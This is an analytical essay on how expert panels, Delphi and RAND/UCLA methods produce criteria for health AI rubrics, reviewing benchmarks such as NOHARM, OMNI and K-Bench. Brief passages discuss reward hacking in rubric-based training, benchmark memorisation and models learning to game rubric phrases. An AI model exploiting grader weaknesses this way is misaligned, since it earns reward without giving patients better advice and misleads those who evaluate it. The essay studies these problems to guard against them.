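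Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, tested how several characteristics of panelists affected their ratings. The 346 participants, English family doctors and mental health professionals in 20 groups, rated treatments for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome. Profession had the largest effect, and age and sex had smaller ones. For chronic fatigue, mental health professionals rated cognitive behavioral therapy about 1.2 points higher than family doctors did on a nine-point scale. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, so even a panel drawn from a national random sample may mostly represent people who like this sort of work.

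### What the panel reads

The organizers also gave some of these English groups, but not others, a review of the research. Among the 16 groups that held meetings, verdicts matched the research on only 51% of 192 scenarios. A match was more likely if the group had received the review or if the research fit what clinicians already believed. Groups made up only of family doctors also matched the research more often than mixed groups did. This complicates the case for mixed panels, though a wider range of opinion is still worth having.

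The way organizers present a finding can matter as much as whether they include it. Murphy and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which 140 people responsible for English health policy rated their support for funding a breast screening program. Average support was 79 out of 100 when they read that screening cut the relative risk of death by 34%, but 38 when they read that it cut the absolute risk by 0.06 percentage points. Only three people realized that both figures came from the same trial results. A panel that read only relative risks could produce a different rubric from an otherwise identical panel that read absolute ones.

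New information does not always change a panel's ratings. *The impact of patient preferences and costs* describes a later exercise in which panelists rated spinal manipulation for chronic low back pain. They discussed 450 scenarios, then heard presentations on patient preferences and costs. For patients who had not had other adequate care, the discussion raised agreement from 18% of scenarios to 39%, and the presentations left that total unchanged. For patients whose other treatment had failed, the presentations added one scenario to the 197 on which the panel already agreed.

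### How much a vote leaves to chance

Even panels with the same specialties and the same reading can differ, because each is a small sample of a profession. In *Concordance of physician ratings with the appropriate use criteria for coronary revascularization*, Chan, Brindis and colleagues (2011) asked 85 cardiologists at 10 American institutions to rate 68 scenarios that an expert panel had also rated. The cardiologists' median ratings gave the same classification as the panel 84% of the time, but individual cardiologists' kappas with the panel ranged from 0.05 to 0.76. A developer who hired one of them to write a rubric might get someone who largely shared the panel's views, or someone whose ratings agreed with the panel's barely more often than chance.

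The cardiologists' median matched the panel on 34 of the 36 scenarios that the panel considered appropriate, but by the study's standard the cardiologists did not agree among themselves on 16 of those 36.

A simple model shows what a larger panel can and can't settle. Suppose a share *p* of all suitable experts would keep a criterion. A developer picks *n* of them at random, where *n* is odd, and they vote without influencing each other. The chance that a majority keeps the criterion is

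$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With three voters and 60% support, for example, all three vote to keep the criterion with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432, for a total of about 0.65. The last column below gives the chance that two separate panels of nine would both keep the criterion or both drop it.

| Support among all experts | One author keeps it | Three voters | Nine voters | 21 voters | Two panels of nine decide alike |
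|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.998 |

If 90% of experts want a criterion, one author in ten working alone would omit it, but a panel of nine almost never would. The panel helps much less when only 60% of experts want the criterion. Two panels of nine would then make the same decision 61% of the time, compared with 52% for two single authors, which is barely above the 50% expected by chance.

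Suppose 60% of physicians would keep criterion D, which recommends an anti-inflammatory drug first, and every panel accepts A, B and C and rejects E. Even if every panel followed its procedure perfectly, only about 73% of nine-member panels would include D, so the "keep moving" and "ibuprofen" answers would tie. The other 27% would leave it out, so training would favor the "keep moving" answer.

A stricter threshold moves this problem to different criteria. If a criterion needs seven votes out of nine, one supported by 60% of experts passes 23% of the time, and one with 90% support passes 95% of the time. But one with 70% support now passes only 46% of the time, so its inclusion depends heavily on which experts are on the panel.

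Real panelists also influence each other, and organizers rarely pick them at random. Nine surgeons who trained together, for example, provide less information than nine independent panelists would. Murphy and colleagues judge that reliability falls quickly below about six members and improves slowly above about 12. For some purposes even 12 is too few. In one 1972 study they cite, 16 to 28 judges were needed to rate the quality of a single patient's care with a reliability of 0.95.

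Panel size may also explain why Delphi groups gave more repeatable verdicts than nominal groups in an earlier comparison by Hutchings, Raine and colleagues in England. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the Delphi groups in this research, which worked by mail, had about 42 members each, while the nominal groups, which met, had about 11. A median of 42 ratings should be steadier than a median of 11 whatever the method, so the meetings themselves may account for less of the difference.

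Since no affordable panel will settle a criterion that divides the profession, the developer should at least flag it. The simplest way is to report the panel's vote. Fitch and colleagues describe a more elaborate method, software from researchers in Rotterdam that used a statistical model of one panel's ratings to estimate how likely a repeat of the exercise would be to reach the same verdict. For one kind of patient with an enlarged prostate, it estimated a 96% chance that a new panel would again rate surgery appropriate, and a 98% chance for a type of drug called an alpha-blocker. A rubric could include a similar estimate beside each criterion. The estimate would probably be too high if the next panel had a different mix of specialties, because the model uses only the first panel's ratings.

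### Whether the verdicts were right

Agreement between panels doesn't show that either one is right. In a theoretical study from 1978, cited by Murphy and colleagues, using more than about five judges brought no benefit when the judges agreed closely but their opinions bore little relation to the truth.

Some differences between panels reflect changes in the field rather than error. In the 1980s, two panels rated the same 96 uses of coronary angiography four years apart. According to the table that Murphy and colleagues reproduce, the panels classified 82 of them the same way. None of the other 14 moved between appropriate and inappropriate, and the changes came in areas where cardiology had changed.

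Patient outcomes are a better test of whether the criteria are correct. Fitch and colleagues describe a 1995 study of people who needed revascularization according to a US panel's criteria. After adjustment for other differences, those who had the procedure were less likely to die than those who did not. They also reported less angina (chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart).

Hemingway and colleagues found a larger difference in a study of 2,552 patients with coronary artery disease. Bypass surgery was appropriate for 1,353 of them according to a panel's ratings, but 26% of these patients received only medical treatment. They died or had a nonfatal heart attack at about four times the rate of those who had surgery (hazard ratio 4.08, 95% confidence interval 2.82 to 5.93). Outcomes were also related to the panel's ratings along the whole scale, which suggests that the difference between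 a 6 and an 8 can be informative.

These patients weren't randomly assigned to treatments. Doctors may have kept frailer people away from surgery for reasons the researchers couldn't fully adjust for, and those people would have done worse anyway. In a letter to the journal, *Underuse of Coronary Revascularization Procedures*, Modest (2001) asked what the panel's criteria were based on. This matters for rubrics too, because if the panelists mostly repeated the results of earlier trials, good outcomes confirm the trials but are weak evidence of the panelists' judgment where no trial exists.

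A RAND panel's 1984 ratings of carotid endarterectomy allowed a cleaner test, because only one randomized trial existed at the time and six more followed over the next 14 years. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria* (Shekelle, Chassin and Park, 1998) compared the panel's ratings with the new results. The trials confirmed the ratings for 44 scenarios and refuted none. This is the best evidence that a panel can be right before the trials are done, although two of the three authors had helped to develop RAM. The 44 scenarios covered almost 30% of the operations performed in 1981, and the trials did not test the panel's other ratings.

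An agreed verdict on the same operation can also be wrong in practice. *The Appropriateness of Carotid Endarterectomy* (Winslow, Solomon and colleagues, 1991) examined operations in three parts of the United States and found that 9.8% of patients died within 30 days of surgery or left the hospital with lasting damage from a stroke. It concluded that at that rate or above, the operation would not be warranted even for patients whose condition made it "appropriate," because the risks would almost certainly outweigh the benefits. Panelists using RAM imagine an average surgeon, so their agreement did not protect patients whose surgeons had worse results than the panelists assumed.

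A second panel would probably have made the same assumption and confirmed the verdict. Rubric criteria contain such assumptions too. The advice in criterion E to see a doctor within two weeks rests on the assumption that the person with back pain can get an appointment. If a panel writes these assumptions next to its criteria, the developer can check whether they hold for the people who use the model.

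## Health AI rubrics that have used expert panels

Several teams have asked expert panels to choose or rate the criteria in a health AI rubric. Most used only parts of Delphi or RAM, so "Delphi" and "consensus" can mean very different procedures in different papers. All these teams built their rubrics to test models or help people evaluate them, not to train them.

### NOHARM and the RAND/UCLA scale

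NOHARM, a benchmark for medical advice, borrows the most from RAM. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025) built it from 100 cases in which primary care doctors had asked Stanford specialists for written advice. Specialist reviewers made small changes to 61% of the cases, such as adding missing details or another acceptable treatment.

The team then asked eight language models for appropriate and inappropriate recommendations on each case. The models produced 17,278 options, such as ordering a certain blood test or starting a certain drug. With help from two models, a physician merged the near-duplicates, leaving 4,249 options, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option without seeing one another's ratings. The 29 physicians on the panel gave 12,747 ratings in all.

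Their nine-point scale combined RAM's definition of appropriateness with the World Health Organization's levels of harm. The last column shows how much each option counts in a model's score.

| Rating | Class | Possible error | Harm | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | appropriate | leaving it out | severe | 24 |
| 8 | appropriate | leaving it out | moderate | 8 |
| 7 | appropriate | leaving it out | mild | 1 |
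| 4 to 6 | uncertain | none | none | 1/3 |
| 3 | inappropriate | recommending it | mild | 1 |
| 2 | inappropriate | recommending it | moderate | 8 |
| 1 | inappropriate | recommending it | severe | 24 |

The ratings became the scoring key. A language model grader matches an answer's recommendations to the list and calculates two weighted shares. Precision, *P*, is the share of the matched recommendations that the physicians rated appropriate. Recall, *R*, is the share of the appropriate options that the answer includes. The score is

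$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

so an answer can't do well by recommending everything or by saying very little.

Wu and colleagues, not the physicians, chose the weights. They tried many combinations and picked one that kept the ranking of models stable. If the back pain criteria A, B and C had final ratings of 9, 8 and 7, they would carry weights of 24, 8 and 1. An answer that left out C, the advice to stay active, would have a recall of 32/33, or 0.97, while one that left out A, the warning signs, would have 9/33, or 0.27.

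NOHARM keeps RAM's scale, its three ranges and its instruction to ignore cost. Wu and colleagues don't describe a panel meeting or a second round of rating, so raters apparently had no chance to discover that they had pictured different patients. The specialists' earlier work on the cases may have prevented some of these misunderstandings. Raters could mark options as equivalent alternatives or as depending on another option, which would suit a drug that is safe to prescribe only after asking the patient about kidney disease.

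The scale also merges appropriateness and necessity, which RAM rates separately, so leaving out any appropriate option counts as an error. The low weight for mild harm limits the effect on scores. Still, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many omissions involved counseling and follow-up, which models and general physicians may not have treated as part of the task.

### What the 95.5% agreement covers

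Wu and colleagues counted the raters as agreeing if their three ratings fell within a three-point range, such as 7, 8 and 9. By this standard, the raters agreed on 95.5% of the options rated appropriate or inappropriate. The ratings were identical or nearly identical in 84% of cases.

The 95.5% agreement figure excludes the uncertain options, where experts are most likely to differ. For example, if an option is classed by its middle rating, ratings of 2, 5 and 8 make it uncertain, so this wide split doesn't lower the figure. The figure also isn't corrected for chance agreement. It is good evidence that specialists agree about clearly good and clearly bad advice, but it provides little evidence about disputed advice.

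Three raters are also too few to detect a divided profession. In the RAM example, nine physicians' ratings (2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9) made criterion D uncertain. Of the 84 possible trios of those physicians, 50 would find D appropriate by their median rating, 19 inappropriate and only 15 uncertain.

Wu and colleagues were more cautious about rating harm as severe. An option counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way. Otherwise it dropped to moderate and lost two-thirds of its weight. This keeps one alarmed physician from dominating the score, but it also means that a single lower rating can reduce the weight of a real emergency.

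The benchmark distinguishes between models. Depending on the model, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

### Language models as a source of candidate criteria

In a classic Delphi or a nominal group, the experts supply the first list of ideas. NOHARM used eight models instead, which generated far more options than a few physicians could have written in an afternoon. NOHARM also asked the models for inappropriate recommendations, which gave the panel candidates for penalties that a group focused on good advice might neglect.

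If all eight models overlook an option, the panel may never see it, because the physicians checked the list for plausibility, not for gaps. The resulting test could then miss an omission common to every model. Wu and colleagues recognize that using general-purpose models to propose and grade options could favor such models, but they consider this unlikely to be a serious problem, partly because several specialized clinical tools scored higher. Those scores are reassuring about favoritism, but they don't show whether advice is missing from the list. A developer could reduce the risk of omissions by asking each specialist to write down a few options before seeing the models' list.

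Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026) also used models to draft the criteria for *MedDialogRubrics*, but gave their experts less to do. The benchmark, from the Chinese company Ant Group, tests whether a model asks patients the right questions, using 5,200 invented cases and more than 60,000 criteria. One model proposes criteria using medical guidelines, another scores them, and a third rewrites those that fall short. Three experts then vote independently on each criterion, which is kept if at least two of them vote to keep it.

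The experts can also suggest changes, and the team merges overlapping criteria and rewords others in response. The team doesn't describe a second vote, so possibly no expert approved the final wording. Like a nominal group's ballots, the votes also don't show how strongly an expert objects to a criterion. But even a simple vote by three people on each of 60,000 criteria takes at least 180,000 decisions.

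*PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, used a model to combine criteria written by two fellows (doctors training in a specialty). The model merged criteria with the same meaning and kept any that only one fellow had written. Keeping those guards against omissions, whereas requiring both fellows to agree would guard against personal preferences. In the original back pain example, keeping all the criteria from the two physicians' rubrics would favor the "ibuprofen" answer, while keeping only the shared ones would favor the "keep moving" answer.

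Experts can also set the framework before anyone generates detailed criteria. For *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three radiation oncologists discussed what a good answer should achieve at each stage of treatment for nasopharyngeal cancer. They turned their conclusions into reusable templates and later reviewed every criterion generated for individual patients. This gives experts more control over what the rubric covers than voting on a finished list would, but the discussion was informal, so one oncologist's opinion could have counted for more than the others' without any record of it.

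### Panels that revised a draft until nobody objected

PDSQI-9 is a set of nine criteria for judging how well a language model summarizes a patient's medical records. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes a "semi-Delphi" process with three rounds and nine people: three physicians, two software developers, two data scientists, a computer scientist and a quality improvement specialist.

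In the first round, the group reviewed research and chose to start from an older set of criteria for physician-written notes. It removed two criteria that overlapped with others and added two, on citing sources and avoiding stigmatizing language. In the second round, it refined the definitions and scoring instructions. In the third, three physicians tested the criteria, and the group kept revising until all three agreed.

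These rounds were drafting stages. The paper doesn't describe anonymous ratings, statistical feedback or a threshold for accepting a criterion. The three testers were also the three physicians on the panel, so they were approving their own work. The procedure could still have produced clear and useful criteria, but it provided less protection from group pressure than the term "semi-Delphi" suggests.

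Seven physicians then used PDSQI-9 to score summaries. Their reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), was 0.867, where 1 would be perfect. That is the reliability of an average over several raters. If $r_k$ is the reliability of the average of *k* raters, the reliability of one rater is

$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k - (k-1)\,r_k}$$

This gives 0.48 with seven raters and 0.62 with four, which is closer to the number who scored a typical summary. The raters had also trained together on example cases. The result shows that trained physicians can apply the criteria fairly consistently as a group, but not whether another panel would have chosen the same nine criteria.

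Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) later used language models to grade summaries with PDSQI-9 in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*. The initials of all nine original panelists match names on this paper's author list, so the panelists were apparently part of the study team. The best grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an intraclass correlation coefficient of 0.818 with the physicians' median scores on 40 test summaries. It took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about 10 minutes for a physician.

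Croxford and colleagues also tried letting several model graders discuss their scores, but the best group did worse, with an ICC of 0.768. Model graders, like people, can evidently agree prematurely. In one example, a grader assigned to score harshly and another assigned to score generously both gave a summary 5 out of 5 for organization, while the physicians' median score and o3-mini's score when working alone were both 3.

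OMNI, a rubric for evaluating health content made by AI, was developed with a larger panel that reached agreement in a similar way. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) describe how they drew on 69 publications for a first draft. Twenty-three experts, all investigators in the study, then commented on the draft in three rounds of email. The team had decided in advance that the rubric could go forward if nobody had a substantive objection, and nobody did in the third round.

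Under this rule, a single determined critic can hold up the rubric, so minorities have more power than they do under a 70% threshold. But the rule also counts silence as support. A busy colleague who finds one criterion pointless may stay silent to avoid delaying a project that carries their name, and the result won't show how many people did this.

The final rubric has 10 broad criteria, such as accuracy, safety and empathy, each scored on a four-point scale. Fifteen clinicians, two of whom had also been on the panel, tested a version of it on 250 items, including answers to health questions on Reddit and AI-generated videos. Pairs of clinicians chose the same point on the scale 31% to 53% of the time, depending on the type of content. When Cornelisse and colleagues reduced the scale to "agree" and "disagree," pairs gave the same answer 59% to 80% of the time. Nobody on the panel objected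 to scoring empathy or safety, but the clinicians often differed about whether an answer was empathetic or safe. Atomic criteria move some of that disagreement to the panel stage, where the developer can deal with it before scoring begins.

A Hong Kong team combined the roles of panel and developer even more closely. *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* describes a two-round "modified Delphi" held in 2026. The experts first scored possible test questions alone, then met to choose 25 of them and agree on criteria for usefulness and safety. They used the second round to review errors in the chatbots' answers and write a better prompt, not to rate the criteria again. Because the same people set the criteria and designed the prompt, a higher score afterward could be partly due to the prompt including what the judges were looking for.

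### A more orthodox Delphi for health chatbots

Researchers in China came closer to a standard Delphi when they developed a quality index for health chatbots, published in 2026. A seven-person team drafted 34 detailed criteria and grouped them under broader headings. Sixteen outside experts then rated each heading and criterion from 1 to 5 for importance, feasibility and sensitivity, meaning how much it would affect the result. Fifteen completed the second round. To stay in the index, an item needed an average rating of at least 3.5 and a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) below 0.25.

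The final index has 28 detailed criteria, but the stated rule didn't remove any of the others. In the first round, every item averaged above 3.5. Ratings for six items varied too much, but the team kept all six to be rated again. It then dropped seven criteria that had met both numerical requirements, citing the experts' comments, overlap or poor feasibility.

Some of these decisions are hard to predict from the ratings. Data and system security averaged 4.94 out of 5 for importance, but the team removed it because they considered it a matter for the underlying model and not a main focus of the index. They also removed the criterion on the relevance of a chatbot's questions for poor feasibility, but kept another criterion with the same feasibility score of 4.19. Both decisions may have been justified, but they show that a panel with a numerical threshold can still leave much of the selection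 to the organizers.

The experts' agreement was also not as high as the researchers said. The researchers measured it with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0, when the experts' rankings are unrelated, to 1, when they are identical. For importance, *W* fell from 0.20 in the first round to 0.13 in the second. The results were statistically significant, but that only means the rankings were probably not unrelated. One likely reason for the low figures is that the experts rated nearly everything highly, so small differences in ratings determined the rankings.

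Next, the experts had to weigh the items against each other using the analytic hierarchy process. In this method, experts compare two items at a time and rate how much more important one is, from 1 for equally important to 9 for extremely more important. Software turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1.

| Category | Average importance, round 2 | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and compliance | 4.93 | 0.48 |
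| Health consultation | 4.87 | 0.41 |
| User experience | 4.67 | 0.11 |

The experts rated user experience almost as important as the other categories, but their comparisons gave it about a quarter of the others' weight. A rubric developer who turned average ratings directly into points would have missed this difference. However, the software automatically adjusted inconsistent sets of comparisons, such as those in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so the weights aren't purely the experts' own.

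Some of the 28 criteria suit a company audit better than a rubric because a grader can't assess them from a chatbot's answer. Examples include whether the developer has an ethics committee and how it manages access by minors.

### Consensus in name only

*ClinConsensus*, the Chinese clinical benchmark, has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. It also has a bank of 73 shared "consensus-level" criteria, compiled from existing benchmarks, interviews with experts and published research. The paper doesn't describe a vote, a threshold or rounds of rating for these 73.

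The developers treat the bank as a reference for the physicians who write each case's 30 criteria, so a weak item matters less than it would in a fixed checklist. Several items are sensible reminders, such as answering the main question early, asking for missing information and not inventing drugs. Others need more work before a grader could use them. One combines a user's income, location, job, family duties and tolerance for risk. Another covers whether a model understands different languages and dialects equally well, which nobody can judge from a single answer. A panel that rated importance and feasibility separately would probably have caught both problems.

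*A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* uses the word "consensus" even more loosely, treating one expert's opinion as "specialty consensus" once a second clinician has reviewed it. If 40% of a specialty wants a criterion, two experts chosen at random will both want it 16% of the time. The chance is probably higher when the second expert starts from the first one's list.

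Both benchmarks also excluded cases on which current models scored too well. *ClinConsensus* dropped a case if leading models scored 50% or more, and the smaller comparison kept only tasks on which three models averaged less than 60%. This keeps the tests challenging, but it may also favor eccentric rubrics, because models will score badly on an ordinary case if its author included several personal preferences in the rubric. A panel's ratings would help distinguish such cases from hard ones.

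### Mental health rubrics

Mental health developers have used experts in other ways. Clinicians, suicide prevention experts and AI developers together designed VERA-MH, which tests how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, *VERA-MH*, 2026). They then invited public comments for 60 days, including from people with lived experience, advocacy groups and policymakers. They did this because they saw choosing what to measure as a form of power, and thought that those who choose often don't document their choices.

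A public comment period can reach people a panel's organizers wouldn't think to invite, and those people can point out what is missing. But respondents are self-selected, and the developers decide which comments to accept. Without ratings, readers can't tell whether a change had wide support.

The rubric's five parts cover detecting risk, confirming it, guiding the person to human help, being supportive, and respecting the limits of AI. A grader answers up to 35 narrow questions, starting with the most serious failures. Belli and colleagues found that this structure made both clinicians and models more consistent than earlier versions did. Clinicians using it reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77.

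In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians independently rated simulated conversations, and the researchers combined their ratings into a standard for checking the language model grader. This kind of consensus concerns how to apply a rubric and does not establish whether the rubric contains the right criteria.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach on a larger scale. It covers suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, with 47 items to score. Six clinicians rated 151 conversations, with at least three ratings for each. The most common answer became the standard, and two members of the research team settled ties and discrepancies. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4% of the items that counted toward the score, but only 65.7% of the time on the severity of suicide risk.

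The language model grader matched the clinicians' consensus 94.2% of the time, and Vowels and colleagues conclude that it was more consistent than the clinicians were with each other. The comparison favors the grader, because a consensus contains fewer random errors than one clinician's ratings. Suppose every item had two possible answers and each clinician independently gave the correct one with probability *p*. Two clinicians would then agree with probability

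$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This equals 0.894 when *p* is about 0.94. By this rough estimate, a typical clinician would match the correct answer about as often as the grader matched the consensus.

### What each team borrowed

The table covers how each team chose or rated its criteria. A dash means that its paper doesn't describe the feature.

| Rubric | Private rating of criteria | Repeated rating | Feedback between rounds | Rule for disagreement | Panel separate from authors |
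|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOHARM | yes, blind to other raters | – | – | three-point range; unanimity for "severe" | not stated |
| PDSQI-9 | – | no, repeated drafting | revised drafts | revise until all testers agree | apparently not |
| OMNI | – | no, repeated comments | revised drafts | no substantive objections | no |
| Chatbot index | questionnaires | yes | – | limit on the spread of ratings | apparently yes |
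| MedDialogRubrics | yes, independent votes | – | – | two of three votes | described as independent |
| ClinConsensus (73 shared criteria) | – | – | – | – | not stated |
| Hong Kong criteria | – | – | – | – | not stated |
| VERA-MH | – | – | public comments | – | designers and outside commenters |

Only the chatbot index clearly had people rate the same criteria twice. None of the papers describes showing panelists the spread of the group's ratings before they rated again, which is central to both Delphi and RAM. NOHARM and MedDialogRubrics kept their raters apart, which protected them from group pressure but also prevented them from learning from one another. PDSQI-9 and OMNI brought their experts together, so they could learn from one another but were exposed to group pressure.

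### Why the panels worked on tests

Training a model on a rubric's cases makes those cases unreliable for testing it. Wu and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning a small medical model on the public 30% of NOHARM's cases. It scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones, so it had memorized answers without becoming a generally better adviser. Vowels and colleagues keep K-Bench's working materials private for the same reason. A developer training on panel-approved criteria therefore needs separate cases for training and testing, even if both sets use the same criteria.

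*Health-SCORE* (2026) developed criteria for training without convening a new panel. It took criteria that physicians had written for individual HealthBench conversations, used software to group those with similar meanings, and wrote one general criterion for each group. Experts reviewed the groups, moved misplaced criteria and removed outliers. This produced 29 shared criteria for tasks that involve health data, intended to serve as a reward.

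This is a little like the first round of a Delphi, because criteria that many physicians wrote independently probably have broad support. But counting how often physicians wrote a criterion doesn't show how many would have objected to it. Removing outliers may also discard a rare but important warning. A panel could rate the 29 criteria privately, which would be far more manageable than rating all of HealthBench's original criteria.

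## From an agreed list to a training reward

A panel's list needs more work before it can be used to train a model. Guideline statements describe what clinicians should do for a kind of patient, but a rubric needs yes-or-no criteria for judging an answer. Somebody has to rewrite each statement as criteria, often after the panel has finished its work.

### How a statement changes on the way

Suppose the back pain panel agreed on this statement: "People with recent low back pain should not routinely have a scan unless they have warning signs." The table shows four rewordings of it applied to three invented answers. The "blanket" answer tells the person they don't need a scan. The "careful" answer says scans rarely help this early, but that numbness around the groin or trouble passing urine needs emergency care and probably a scan. The "silent" answer suggests exercises and never mentions scans.

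| Wording of the criterion | Blanket | Careful | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not recommend a scan | met | not met | met |
| Says a scan is not needed | met | unclear | not met |
| Says a scan is usually not needed at first | met | met | not met |
| Says a scan is usually not needed at first unless there are warning signs | not met | met | not met |

The first wording stays close to the guideline's "should not," but it rewards an answer that doesn't mention scans and fails the best answer. The third wording is the criterion B used throughout this example. It leaves out the exception, so the blanket answer earns all 8 points. Criterion A rewards warning signs separately, but an answer could list them without explaining that they change the advice about scans.

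Losses like this are common. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn British guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer into rules a computer can run. Three clinicians checked every rule. Most rules were correct, and invented content was rare. The most common error was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent," in an otherwise plausible rule.

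A good criterion also has to suit the grader. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) told their experts to test one thing per criterion, avoid overlap and include every fact the grader needs. For example, "Mentions the capital of Canada" is too vague because it doesn't name Ottawa. Criterion A, "covers warning signs," has the same fault. Listing the signs would fix it, but the panelists who approved A may have had different lists in mind.

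The last wording in the table makes two claims, which conflicts with the rule about testing one thing. Graders often pass an answer that meets only half of such a criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied 53,447 cases in which the grader used in training gave credit that three stronger models all refused. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the answer had only one.

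The developer could split B into "says a scan is usually not needed at first" and "says that warning signs would change this," worth 4 points each. The blanket answer would then earn half the points. The panel might think that giving only half of this advice is worth nothing, or that it is dangerous, but nobody has asked the panel about this.

Yes-or-no grading also gives omissions and errors the same score. An answer that never mentions scans and one that tells everybody to get a scan both fail B and earn 0. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) had its grader choose between correct (1), missing (0) and wrong (−1). A separate penalty that describes the fault itself is more common. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which trains models to support hospital doctors, requires this in its instructions. A panel's "should not" therefore has to become something like "recommends an immediate scan for someone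 without warning signs."

Any of these edits can change what the panel agreed to, so the panel should review the new wording. A short private vote would be enough. Gupta and colleagues showed their clinicians the original statement, the rule and a plain-language version of the rule together, and panelists could compare wordings in the same way. If the developer has split a statement, the panelists should also rate each part.

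### Experts change their criteria when they see answers

Panelists often can't tell how a grader will apply a criterion until they see it score answers. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. In three workshops, pairs of teaching experts revised the developers' draft criteria. They then saw the chatbot's answers beside a model grader's scores, disagreed with some of the scores, and tried to fix the criteria by clarifying the wording, refining the scales and adding context.

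The experts made only small changes because they couldn't test whether a new wording altered the scores. One asked for a session where they could edit a criterion and see the result. This evidence comes from a single team outside medicine, but a panel of physicians would face the same difficulty if it never saw how the grader applied its criteria.

*HelpBench* (2026), a benchmark for advice on privacy, safety and security, tested its wording. It had the grader explain its verdicts and revised some descriptions until the grader's scores stopped getting closer to the human ones. If a developer did this to a panel's list without consulting the panel, the final wording might suit the grader but no longer match what the experts meant.

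Late revision also lets organizers bring back items they liked, which a threshold fixed in advance is meant to prevent. Showing the panel sample answers and scores before the final vote is safer.

The chatbot's developers also doubted the importance of any criterion on which most answers scored perfectly. That makes sense for a test meant to distinguish between models, but dropping such a criterion from a training reward is risky. A model that always gives emergency advice may stop if the advice takes up space in its answers and earns no reward.

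### Agreement on a criterion is not agreement on an answer

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians to measure how often physicians disagree about whether an answer meets HealthBench's shared criteria. Each case paired one answer with one criterion, and usually two physicians judged it. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Physicians marked the criteria as met 77% of the time, so two people guessing at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. Comparing the observed disagreement with that rate gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, far below what most of the repeated RAM panels achieved when they rated procedures. Physicians disagreed 25.8% of the time on criteria about emergency referrals, although almost any physician would agree that such referrals matter.

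Borgohain and Mariathas also asked what explained the variation in the "met" and "not met" labels. Differences between physicians, some of whom are stricter than others, accounted for 2.4% of it and differences between criteria for 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% was due to neither.

That last figure includes real differences between answers as well as disagreement between physicians, since two physicians can agree that one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't. It still suggests that replacing a few harsh physicians would do little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

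Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where the conversation was clear but the medicine was uncertain, the rate was 13.4%, almost the same as where nothing was uncertain. These differences left most of the disagreement unexplained.

In training, the grader decides all these cases, the same way thousands of times. If it accepts "watch out for anything unusual" as a warning sign, the model learns to write that, even if half the panel would have failed it. A developer could ask the panelists to score a few dozen sample answers privately, then send back for rewording any criterion they disagree on. For the back pain question, supplying the person's medical history might help more than any change to the criteria.

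### What to do with uncertain items

The simplest way to handle items the panel rated uncertain is to drop them, so they never reach the grader. If the developer drops criterion D, which recommends an anti-inflammatory drug first, making that recommendation doesn't change the rubric score. The model will probably keep whatever habit it learned in earlier training, unless a length penalty discourages the extra sentence.

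The developer could instead score D neutrally. NOHARM does this for uncertain options, counting neither their inclusion nor their omission as an error. A zero-point item has no effect on a simple sum of points, but if the rubric also has a general penalty for unsuitable treatment, the neutral entry exempts D from it.

A third choice is to reward an answer that states the disagreement. D could become "says that doctors differ about starting with an anti-inflammatory drug, and gives a reason on each side," for 5 points. With A, B and C, the rubric would total 27 points. The "keep moving" answer would score 22/27, or 0.81, and the "ibuprofen" answer 17/27, or 0.63. An answer that advised staying active and explained both sides of the disagreement would score 1, so the model would learn to explain the dispute.

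This suits D, which divided the RAM panel, but not E, which most panelists rated in the middle. The model may also learn to write "experts disagree" about everything, since the phrase takes no effort. Requiring a reason for each side makes the points harder to earn, and penalizing invented disputes would also help.

Rewarding the explanation seems best when the disagreement could change the person's decision. For minor matters, dropping the item is simpler and keeps answers short.

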